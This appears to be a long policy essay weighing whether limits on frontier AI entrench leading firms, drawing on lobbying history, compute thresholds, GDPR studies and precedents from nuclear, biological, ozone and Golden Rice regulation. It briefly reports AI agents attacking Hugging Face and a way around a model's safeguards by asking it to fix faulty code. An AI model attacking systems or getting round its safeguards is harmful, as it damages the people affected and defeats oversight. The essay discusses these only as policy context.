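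The entrenchment argument is most persuasive for open-weight models. Many safety duties depend on a developer being able to monitor its users, withdraw a model or shut it down. A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this, so a rule that treats all developers alike may in practice forbid open release. Customers would then lose their main alternative to closed models. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Chinese open-weight models can cost as little as one-thirtieth as much as closed ones.

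After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, its staff tried to investigate the break-in with a commercial frontier model. The model's safeguards blocked them, so they used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models* includes this incident in its account of an open letter by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Huang urged the US government not to impose broad, premature restrictions on open-weight models. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed the letter, but Anthropic did not.

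Amodei replied that Anthropic had never asked for a ban on open-weight models and that harmless ones were a public good. He wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* objects that mandatory tests and a crackdown on distillation could still greatly restrict open models. Yet two of Anthropic's main closed-model rivals signed Huang's letter, which is some evidence against the theory that the leading companies are jointly trying to suppress open competition.

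Openness and safety also conflict regardless of who profits. Thezvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that no law can both let anyone publish any model and deal with catastrophic dangers. That seems right, because users can strip the safeguards from a published model and nobody can recall the copies. If a model could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus, keeping it private would be worth losing a competitor. But this justifies restricting only models that testers have found dangerous, not every large open model.

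### What Anthropic's listing shows about motive

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, eleven days before Amodei published his proposals for a law. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and its value fell to $1.3 trillion after the first day of trading, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Wilcox presented the listing as the result of a long campaign to rig the industry's rules in a Blaze Media opinion article, *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom* (2026). Karpf argued more carefully in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agreed with Amodei about the dangers of a commercial race, but noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing.

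The listing shows that the people asking for these rules have enormous sums at stake in them, but not that they invented the danger. Amodei co-wrote research on AI risks in 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Albergotti (2025), drawing on long experience of corporate spin, concluded in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

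A slowdown would not clearly benefit Anthropic financially either. Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that each version of Claude "directly accelerates development of the next", The Straits Times reports in *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. A legal waiting period before a company may use a new model for research would weaken that advantage, but it would also weaken it for rivals, so the prospectus does not show whether Anthropic would gain or lose.

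Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) distinguishes Amodei's promise to admit outside evaluators from his requests for rules that would also bind competitors. The promise is a credible sign of concern because Anthropic must spend money and give up secrecy to keep it. The requests are weaker evidence of concern, since a company that has already accepted a burden gains an advantage when the state imposes it on everyone else.

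Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode has listed Anthropic's less flattering choices, including spending heavily on faster AI research internally and dropping its unilateral commitments to stop if it could not show a model was safe. Amodei answered with his own list, which included delaying Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China and contributing 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Thezvi accepts that these choices cost the company a great deal, but thinks outside pressure forced several of them.

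Even if we knew exactly why people propose limits, we still wouldn't know whether those limits entrench the companies and states already ahead, because a sincere person can propose a licence that ruins small competitors, and a sensible test can come from someone greedy.

### Who lobbied for which laws

If safety rules protect the leading companies, those companies would probably support them. They had a chance to do so in 2024 with Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 in California. The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to keep the ability to shut their models down and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.

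OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did Andreessen's firm and the start-up investor Y Combinator. OpenAI argued that Congress, not a state, should make such rules. Supporters included Elon Musk, the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Part of his objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public false confidence about smaller ones.

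Anthropic took a position in between. It first asked for changes, and Wiener accepted several, dropping a proposed new state agency and a provision allowing lawsuits against developers for negligent safety practices before any disaster had happened. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Much as Stigler would have predicted, a company with expertise had helped rewrite the rules that would govern it, but the changes made the bill easier for every developer to obey, including Anthropic's rivals.

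Most of the companies that SB 1047 would supposedly have protected opposed it, which counts against the simplest version of the capture theory. A subtler version is still plausible, in which a large company supports a mild national rule but fights a strict state one. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models, and a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which didn't require a licence. OpenAI and Anthropic have both backed two other California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, on outside verification and auditing of AI systems. Audits are a fixed cost that both companies can easily afford, and they don't restrict what a company can train.

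Anthropic's draft for a federal bill, which leaked in autumn 2026, drew accusations of regulatory capture both from critics who thought it covered too many companies and from critics who thought it too weak. A critic quoted by Hot Air said that it defined frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, a threshold low enough to burden much smaller rivals. Thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, complained that it would override state laws without a strong enough federal standard to replace them. The Commerce Department would also have had to ask a court to block a dangerous model. If both criticisms are right, the draft would have applied to much smaller companies while giving the government too little power over the companies it covered. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal government relations, said the company would revise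 the section on state laws. Thezvi notes approvingly that Amodei's November essay asked for a minimum federal standard that states could exceed.

Much of the industry's political money has gone towards preventing strict rules. Leading the Future, a political fund launched in August 2025, had more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group on the other side in February 2026. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for regulations to keep out competitors. It also warns that lawyers, teachers and health-care companies might use a central AI regulator to protect themselves from AI.

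### Whom the thresholds cover

A threshold measured in operations is easier to judge when converted into money. The calculation below assumes that an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. It leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, which can cost more than the final training run.

| Training operations | Rent for the chips | Where the figure appears |
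|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.4 million | Cap in the MIRI draft treaty |
| 10²⁵ | $14 million | EU AI Act, Sanders–Casar pause and, reportedly, Anthropic's draft |
| 10²⁶ | $140 million | State laws in California and New York |
| 10²⁷ | $1.4 billion | Today's frontier models, according to the critic quoted by Hot Air |

SB 53 would not apply to a new company until it had spent about $140 million on chips for one model. The heavier duties would apply only once its annual revenue, including its affiliates' revenue, also passed $500 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's xAI probably meet both conditions, and few others do. Compliance costs cannot be keeping ordinary start-ups away from the frontier, because the chips alone cost far more than any start-up would spend on paperwork.

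A threshold of 10²⁵ covers many more models. By June 2025, Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 above it, from developers in several countries. The threshold still misses some strong competitors, such as Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and burdens some weaker models.

Fixed thresholds also catch smaller companies over time. If the price of computing falls by 30% a year, a run that costs $140 million today will cost about $24 million in five years. A revenue test, like the one in the FRONTIER Act before Congress, slows this down. Thezvi reports that the Act's full licensing scheme applies only above very high levels of revenue and AI spending. One early critic feared that the regulator could lower those levels. Congress could prevent that by fixing them in the statute.

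### Evidence from Europe's privacy law

Nobody has measured how frontier AI laws affect competition, because the first ones are new. The closest evidence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union began to enforce in May 2018. It covers almost every organisation that handles Europeans' personal data, whatever its size.

Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied the GDPR's effects in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023). They recorded the outside vendors that more than 27,000 leading websites used for services such as advertising and audience measurement. One week after enforcement began, websites' use of these vendors for EU visitors had fallen by 15%, and the vendor market had become 17% more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small vendors than those owned by Google and Facebook.

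The three measured concentration with a standard index, the sum of the squares of the companies' market shares. For three companies with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. If the smallest leaves and the others divide its customers in proportion to their size, the index rises to about 0.53. By the end of 2018 the overall increase in concentration had disappeared, but it persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely.

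Rebecca Janssen and colleagues found a larger effect in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), which followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half in the quarters after the law took effect. Using a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide to launch them, the team estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run, before counting any gain in privacy. Their comparison is weaker than the website study's in one respect, because the Play Store is global and has no obvious group of similar apps that the law didn't affect.

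Both studies support the critics where a rule covers everyone. Requiring every AI developer to hold a licence could plausibly reduce the number of small companies in the same way. The studies are less relevant to SB 53, because the GDPR has nothing like its $500 million exemption. The website study does suggest how an exemption could backfire. Websites chose the large vendors partly because they seemed safer, and a hospital might similarly refuse to buy from an exempt AI start-up that no auditor had examined. The start-up would then lose the customer despite avoiding the cost of certification.

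### A cap binds the leaders, but their old models survive

A cap on training seems to make it easier for new companies to compete with the leaders. Under the MIRI limit of 10²⁴ operations, a company used to training runs of 10²⁷ would have to make its next one a thousand times smaller, while a start-up with $1 million to spend would be unaffected. Anyone who could raise $1.4 million could train as large a new model as Google could. The leaders would keep their data, customers and experienced staff, but they would lose the advantage of having the most chips for training.

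The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, but nobody else could legally train one as good as the best of them until better methods made training 1,000 times more efficient. If efficiency triples every year, that would take ln(1,000)/ln(3), or about 6.3 years. If the draft's ban on research halved the speed of progress, it would take more than 12. Until then, the owners of today's best models would compete only with one another at that level, and they could charge higher prices as a result.

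Governments could correct this by making the owners license those models to other companies at a regulated price, or by letting a public body run copies for everyone. Neither option would require a larger training run. The owners would object that they had paid for the models, but the treaty would have given them a legal monopoly for free. A pause of a few months would raise the same problem on a much smaller scale.

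### Development without limits also concentrates power

Even without regulation, few companies can compete at the frontier, though critics of limits often compare a regulated market with one open to anybody. Each tenfold increase in the size of a training run multiplies the cost of entry by about ten, unless computing gets cheaper. AI that does research could widen the gap further, since the company with the best internal model would also build the next one fastest.

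António Guterres made this argument at the Bridgetown summit in November 2026. He said that power had once moved between countries but was now passing from states "to a small number of companies and persons", according to dpa-AFX. Mia Mottley, his host, added that only governments willing to regulate could restrain this concentration of power. Alberto thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic already dominate the frontier and that other companies will find it hard to catch up.

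The critics' best evidence is that other developers have followed the leaders closely. In 2026, open-weight models were only a few months behind closed ones, despite their developers' far smaller budgets, and customers have benefited from the cheaper option. A rule that stopped these followers would remove the strongest check on the leaders that now exists. If the rule slowed only the leaders instead, the gap would narrow, which would help competition but revive the worry that less careful developers will catch up.

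The most direct threat to competition may come from agreements between the leading companies. In September Amodei asked for antitrust waivers so that companies could coordinate their pace. Altman replied that they could start safety work without waiting for an exemption, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supported independent audits but said that AI "cannot be controlled by a handful of entities". Companies that meet to discuss how fast to improve their products could easily also discuss prices. A government could reduce that risk by limiting the waiver to named safety measures, attending the meetings and publishing the companies' agreements.

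### Countries that are behind

A freeze would preserve the gaps between countries as well as those between companies. The UN's scientific panel cites an estimate that the United States and China have about 90% of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, which leaves about 10% for the other 191 UN members. Some of those members would see a worldwide cap as dividing states into two classes, as the nuclear treaty did.

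The Chinese newspaper Global Times has already accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" in technology, as Alberto reports. The accusation is partly true, because Amodei openly wants chip controls to keep China behind. His main fear, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI*, is that an authoritarian government could use superior AI to gain permanent military dominance or repress its own people. Even if that fear is justified, Beijing would understandably not regard chip controls as neutral safety policy.

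Most countries have no frontier laboratory to restrict, so they have more to fear from losing access to foreign models than from a cap on development. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026 cut off customers everywhere. Mythos returned first to "more than 100 American institutions", as thezvi reports in *The Once And Future Fable #5*. The suspension set off a European debate about what would happen if Washington permanently cut off Europe's access to American AI. FrenchWeb's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu’elle n’était pas souveraine* argues that the greater surprise was that American laboratories were just as dependent on Washington.

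None of this required a treaty, but a badly written one could make the dependence worse by leaving the world with two or three permanent suppliers, all in countries that might cut off a customer during a dispute. A better treaty would promise countries without laboratories continued access to existing models if they agreed not to host larger training runs. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, argued in Bridgetown that AI should spread faster, especially in the global South. Microsoft would profit from that, but countries could adopt existing models faster even under a cap on new ones.

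### New powers for governments

To enforce a low cap, governments would need to know who owns even small groups of chips and what researchers are working on. Officials could misuse that knowledge against political opponents or foreign competitors, and governments rarely give up surveillance powers.

A lower cap needs much more surveillance. The MIRI draft's cap requires tracking every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. At the speed assumed in the table of rents, a thousand of those chips would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the cap were set at that level, inspectors could probably ignore every site with fewer than a thousand chips, which would spare most universities and small companies. But it would also allow training runs a hundred times larger than the MIRI draft treats as safe.

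Governments can also abuse the power to approve models. In spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, although it had no specific authority to block a model. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

The June order was harsher and no clearer. Officials justified it by citing a way around Fable's safeguards, which thezvi, in *AI #173*, describes as asking the model to fix faulty code. He says two other models on the market could easily find the same weaknesses, and no developer could remove the fault without making the model bad at programming. If he is right, the government shut down a product for something competing products also did. Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon earlier in the year. Nobody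 has shown that the order was a punishment, but outsiders can't rule it out because the government has published neither the order nor its reasons.

A president could apply this kind of pressure far more easily if licensing left only a handful of companies in the business rather than several hundred. Amodei told CBS that a single government could abuse AI "just as easily as a single company could", according to Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*. He preferred some form of joint oversight by elected governments, which he expected to take years to build.

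### Designs that entrench less

Each kind of limit favours somebody, and legislators can reduce most of these advantages if they plan for them.

| Kind of limit | Who gains most | What would reduce the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and reports | Companies that can spread the cost over large sales | A revenue threshold and publicly funded tests |
| Licences for training | Companies with income while they wait | Published criteria and a deadline for each decision |
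| A cap on training | Owners of larger models built before it | A duty to license those models to others |
| A pact between companies | Its founding members | Open membership and a government observer |
| Chip controls | The country that imposes them | Guaranteed access for countries that accept inspections |

Some of these remedies reduce safety. If a training run may go ahead when the regulator misses its deadline, an underfunded agency will let dangerous models through. If the run stays blocked, the deadline does little to help start-ups. A government could avoid this choice by paying for enough examiners to meet the deadlines, perhaps through a fee that rises with the size of the training run, so that the largest developers pay for most of the system.

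Public testers would help with regulatory capture as well as cost, because officials who can run their own tests do not have to take a company's word for what is dangerous. Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise inside government and among independent groups, and giving AI research sources of money outside the industry. Liability also burdens newcomers less than a licence does, since a careful company pays little unless it causes harm. But a start-up may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, and compulsory insurance would bring back some of the fixed cost.

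Exempting small companies is the simplest remedy, but it is safe only while building a dangerous model is expensive. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a model that needs $140 million of computing today will need less than $2 million in four years, even if chips get no cheaper. Legislators would then have to extend the rules to hundreds of small developers, with all the costs that critics describe, or leave a known danger unregulated.

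## What happened when other technologies were limited?

Earlier limits on dangerous technologies had uneven results. One treaty nearly eliminated the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and another helped keep the number of nuclear-armed countries down to nine. But the Soviet Union secretly broke a ban on biological weapons for more than fifteen years. Restrictions on nuclear power and genetically modified rice probably cost lives, though other obstacles also delayed both.

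### Nuclear weapons

In 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs and offered to give them up. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) traces the offer to a plan that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer helped write. Under the plan, a UN authority would have owned all the raw material for bombs and run every dangerous plant. It would have spread these plants among several countries so that no country gained a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.

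Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, changed it in his own country's favour. The Soviet Union would have had to take the first risk by opening its resources to a survey at the start, while the United States kept its bombs until a late stage. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to take the first risk, and proposed instead that all bombs be destroyed within three months and that the veto remain.

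That December, ten countries voted for the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it. The United States and the Soviet Union had both kept developing bombs during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first in August 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe think any one of several problems, including mistrust and conflicts elsewhere, would have been enough to make the talks fail. They write that by mid-1946 both sides were negotiating largely for propaganda.

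Governments settled for much less in the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970. It allows nuclear weapons only to the five countries that had exploded one before 1967. All other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they get help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the five will negotiate disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites an argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that this treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

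President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today. His figure was a warning about what could happen without action, so the whole difference can't be credited to the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. American promises to defend allies such as Japan and West Germany also gave them less reason to build a bomb, and Washington put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their weapons programs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it before testing a bomb in 2006.

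The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) did little to limit the countries that already had nuclear weapons. The world's stockpile peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986, sixteen years after the treaty took effect. Countries without nuclear weapons bore most of the burden, because they accepted inspections and a permanently lower status. India refused to join partly for this reason.

Inspectors also missed secret nuclear programmes. Until the 1990s they mainly visited sites that governments had declared, and they learned how far Iraq's secret programme had advanced only after the 1991 Gulf War. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group exposed Iran's hidden programme in 2002. UN sanctions and a 2015 agreement followed, but the United States withdrew from the agreement in 2018. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed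 Iranian nuclear sites.

### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans countries from developing, making or storing biological weapons. It has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask questions or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention and then ran a secret biological weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors eventually exposed the programme, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted to it in 1992.

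Negotiators later drafted a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly to protect commercial secrets. AI companies would have the same objection to inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention does provide for inspections, and in 2023 its inspectors confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the stockpiles that members had declared. Yet Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so inspections make compliance more likely but don't guarantee it.

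The ban on biological weapons barely hindered medicine, because it allows research for peaceful and defensive purposes. That exception also made cheating easy, since the same equipment can grow bacteria for vaccines or for weapons. Countries that obeyed the ban gave up a weapon that a rival kept. The United States had already decided in 1969 that it could do without biological weapons, so giving them up was a much smaller sacrifice than giving up its most capable AI would be.

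### Recombinant DNA

In 1973 scientists learned to cut genes from one organism and insert them into bacteria. Some feared that a modified bacterium might escape and spread cancer or resistance to antibiotics. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the danger.

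The pause was narrower than people often remember. It covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and those that might make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Nobody had legal power to enforce it, but it was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The field was small, its members knew one another, and none of them yet had a product to sell. Many also depended on public grants that an agency could withdraw.

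About 150 people met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 and agreed that most of the paused recombinant DNA experiments could resume under safety rules. The pause had lasted seven months. Riskier experiments needed better-sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The US National Institutes of Health issued formal guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years, as experience suggested that the feared dangers were small. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American patients could buy it from 1982.

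The pause therefore delayed work in one part of biology by seven months. James Watson, who had signed the letter, later called it a mistake because the danger proved to be slight. Researchers did not know that in 1974, so the delay was a reasonable precaution. They could end the pause quickly because weakened bacteria and sealed laboratories gave them a practical way to contain the experiments. AI researchers have no equally trusted way to contain highly autonomous systems, so a pause until they found one could last much longer.

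### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, non-flammable gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. Chemists warned in 1974 that the gases could destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first only required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Governments tightened the protocol in 1990 and 1992, requiring rich countries to end almost all CFC production by 1996.

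The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, gave countries strong reasons to join. Members could not trade CFCs with countries outside it, so a government that stayed out lost most of its suppliers and customers. Poorer members had ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid for their new equipment. Every UN member has ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 level by around 2040.

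Governments report their own CFC production, but scientists can check the total by measuring the air. In 2018 researchers found that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, although reported production was close to zero. A second team traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol affordable. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, promised in 1988 to stop making them and went on to sell replacements. Still, when the United States banned CFC asthma inhalers at the end of 2008, the average amount that insured patients paid per inhaler prescription rose to $25, from about $14 in 2004, according to a 2015 study by Anupam Jena and colleagues. Many of the replacement gases also turned out to warm the climate strongly, so governments agreed in 2016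 to reduce those too.

### Nuclear power

Nuclear power shows how a safety rule can cause deaths if people replace the restricted technology with something more dangerous. Kharecha and Hansen estimated in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013) that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971. They calculated how many people would have died if coal and gas had supplied the same electricity. *Life-saving case for nuclear*, an article from the industry news service World Nuclear News, gives the study's upper estimate as over 7.5 million.

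The 1.84 million figure measures the benefit of the reactors that companies built. The harm from restriction depends on how many more they would have built under looser rules, which nobody can observe. In a 2017 paper, Peter Lang tried to estimate the whole shortfall in reactors. He assumed that the falling costs and rapid construction of the industry's early years had continued, and calculated that the extra reactors could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths by 2015. If regulation caused a third of that shortfall, for example, it would account for up to about 3.2 million of those deaths.

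Nuclear power stations are impossible to hide, so regulators could easily check compliance. They could also refuse a licence or order expensive changes during construction. American utilities completed none of the reactors they ordered between 1974 and the end of the century. But many cancellations came before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to much stricter rules. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made large projects more expensive.

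Engineering studies also find several causes for the rising cost of American nuclear plants. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, caused over half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the building that encloses a reactor had more than doubled by 2017, only partly because of safety rules. Regulation can also raise indirect costs, for example when a required redesign leaves workers idle, so the study doesn't show how much of the total increase regulation caused.

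Germany's nuclear phase-out offers clearer evidence about a deliberate limit, because the reactors were already built and construction costs cannot explain their closure. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011, the government closed eight working reactors and scheduled the rest for closure. Stephen Jarvis and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the replacement power, much of it from coal, was causing about 1,100 additional deaths a year from air pollution.

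### Golden Rice

Scientists made Golden Rice by adding genes to rice so that it contains beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack vitamin A can go blind or die of common infections. Researchers had a prototype in 1999, but no country grows it commercially. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against it, and developers had to satisfy rules that do not apply to conventionally bred crops.

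The Philippines approved commercial planting of genetically modified rice in 2021. In April 2024, its Court of Appeals revoked the permit until government agencies "submit proof of safety", according to TRT World's *Philippines blocks 'genetically modified rice' production over safety fears*. Food regulators in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already judged the rice safe to eat. Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025) reports that the order was still in force that December, while the Supreme Court reviewed it. A limit on AI that lasts until developers prove safety could also continue indefinitely unless somebody defines what counts as proof.

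Wesseler and Zilberman (2014), in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition*, estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life in a decade because of the delay. They used a pessimistic estimate of the rice's health benefits, but assumed that it could have been ready in 2002. Their figure counts an average year's benefit in every year of the decade, although farmers would have adopted the rice gradually. They defended their main conclusion against critics in *Golden Rice: no progress to be seen. Do we still need it?* (2016).

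In *Golden Rice Delay Dashboard*, Olvera (2026) estimates that the delay to Golden Rice killed about 106,000 children in eleven countries between 2006 and 2024. The estimate has not been peer reviewed, but Olvera publishes the whole calculation. It assumes that 65% of the beta-carotene survives three to six months of tropical storage, but the same page lists a 2017 measurement of about 13% after ten weeks. Using 13% reduces the estimate to about 40,000 deaths.

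Both estimates attribute nearly all of the delay to opponents and regulators. GMWatch, which campaigns against genetically modified crops, blames technical problems, and the rice did have some. The International Rice Research Institute reported in 2014 that the version it was testing yielded less than ordinary varieties. In 2017 Indian researchers led by Haritha Bollinedi found that a popular Indian variety grew stunted after they bred the new genes into it. India accounts for about three-quarters of the deaths in Olvera's estimate.

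Regulation and technical problems also made each other worse. Each approval covers one insertion of the genes, so developers had to choose a version early and spend years gathering safety evidence for it. When that version performed poorly, they had to repeat much of the work with another.

The Philippine court order is easier to assess, because regulators had already approved the rice and farmers had begun to plant it. Based on Olvera's figures, Golden Rice would prevent about 130 child deaths a year in the Philippines if it replaced all the rice grown there. The order therefore results in at most about that many deaths a year, and fewer in the early years of planting. That is still a serious loss of life to accept over a danger nobody has demonstrated, but it is much smaller than the figures in headlines.

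### Choosing the precedents

People who argue about AI tend to pick the history that suits them. Reason's *Over 100,000 Kids Have Died Due to Greenpeace Blocking Genetically Enhanced Rice* (2026) attributes the deaths to "anti-technology activists". It also mentions Olvera, the research director of the Golden Gate Institute for AI. *Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, cites the American–Soviet agreements that capped nuclear missiles from 1972 as proof that "even bitter rivals" can cooperate. Neither the Golden Rice case nor the missile agreements show how often limits work.

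Six cases are not enough to show how often bans work, because the result depends on which cases are included. Adding human reproductive cloning, which many countries ban and nobody is known to have achieved, would make bans look more effective, while adding America's prohibition of alcohol would make them look less so. The cases are also not a random sample, since governments are more likely to sign treaties that they expect will require them to give up little. There may also be no record of technologies that researchers quietly abandoned after an early warning.

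Zaidi and Dafoe warn that even the whole early history of nuclear control is a single observation, because one large shock could have changed the outcome. They recommend studying how people made decisions at the time. For AI, that means looking at which conditions helped a limit hold and whether those conditions exist today.

### How AI compares

| Technology | Can outsiders see it? | Who had to comply | Substitutes | Commercial value | Clarity of the danger |
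|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Tests and large plants, usually | Governments | Protection by an ally | None for bombs, high for reactors | Very clear after Hiroshima |
| Biological weapons | Rarely | Governments | Other weapons | None for weapons, high for the same equipment | Clear |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Mostly through published research | A small scientific field | Safer bacteria and laboratories | Little at the time | Hypothetical |
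| CFCs | Yes, by measuring the air | Mainly a few chemical companies | Available within years | Moderate | Ozone loss measured |
| Nuclear power | Yes | Utilities and reactor builders | Coal and gas, which kill more people | High | Accidents visible, risk often overestimated |
| Golden Rice | Field trials, yes | A few public institutes, later farmers | Vitamin capsules and a better diet | Low, with free licences for poor farmers | No harm demonstrated |
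| Frontier AI | Large data centres, but not what they compute | A few companies, more as training gets cheaper | Existing and specialised models, for some uses | Very high | Serious incidents, no mass deaths |

AI development is harder to detect than nuclear power but easier to detect than biological weapons work. Inspectors could find the largest training sites about as easily as reactors, but a small team improving a training method would be about as hard to find as a secret biology laboratory. An AI treaty that relied on governments' own reports would repeat the main fault of the ban on biological weapons.

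Advanced AI has few developers today, which favours a limit. But training a capable model keeps getting cheaper, so an AI treaty would have more and more developers to monitor. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) describes nuclear power, by contrast, as resting on "a well-defined set of techniques using specific materials" found only in some places. A bomb still needs kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

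The lack of a substitute for advanced AI is a serious weakness in the comparison with earlier technologies. Refrigerator makers only wanted a gas that cooled food, and another gas could do that, but a developer who wants the most capable general AI system has no safer product to switch to. For a government that fears military defeat, a credible way to verify that its rival had stopped might be a partial substitute, much as an American security guarantee was for Japan.

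Companies also have far more at stake commercially than they did with CFCs, which brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Anthropic and OpenAI depend almost entirely on AI. Zaidi and Dafoe add that a country gains little from more nuclear weapons once it can destroy its attacker even after a surprise attack, whereas nobody can yet see a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. The superpowers accepted the NPT when each already had enough weapons, but neither the US nor the Chinese government thinks it has enough AI.

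Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, but scientists could already measure the hole. The attack on Hugging Face gave governments comparable evidence of damage by AI agents, but it didn't show how likely a catastrophe is. Scientists could also measure every year whether the treaty was working, while nobody has a similar measurement for the risk of losing control of AI.
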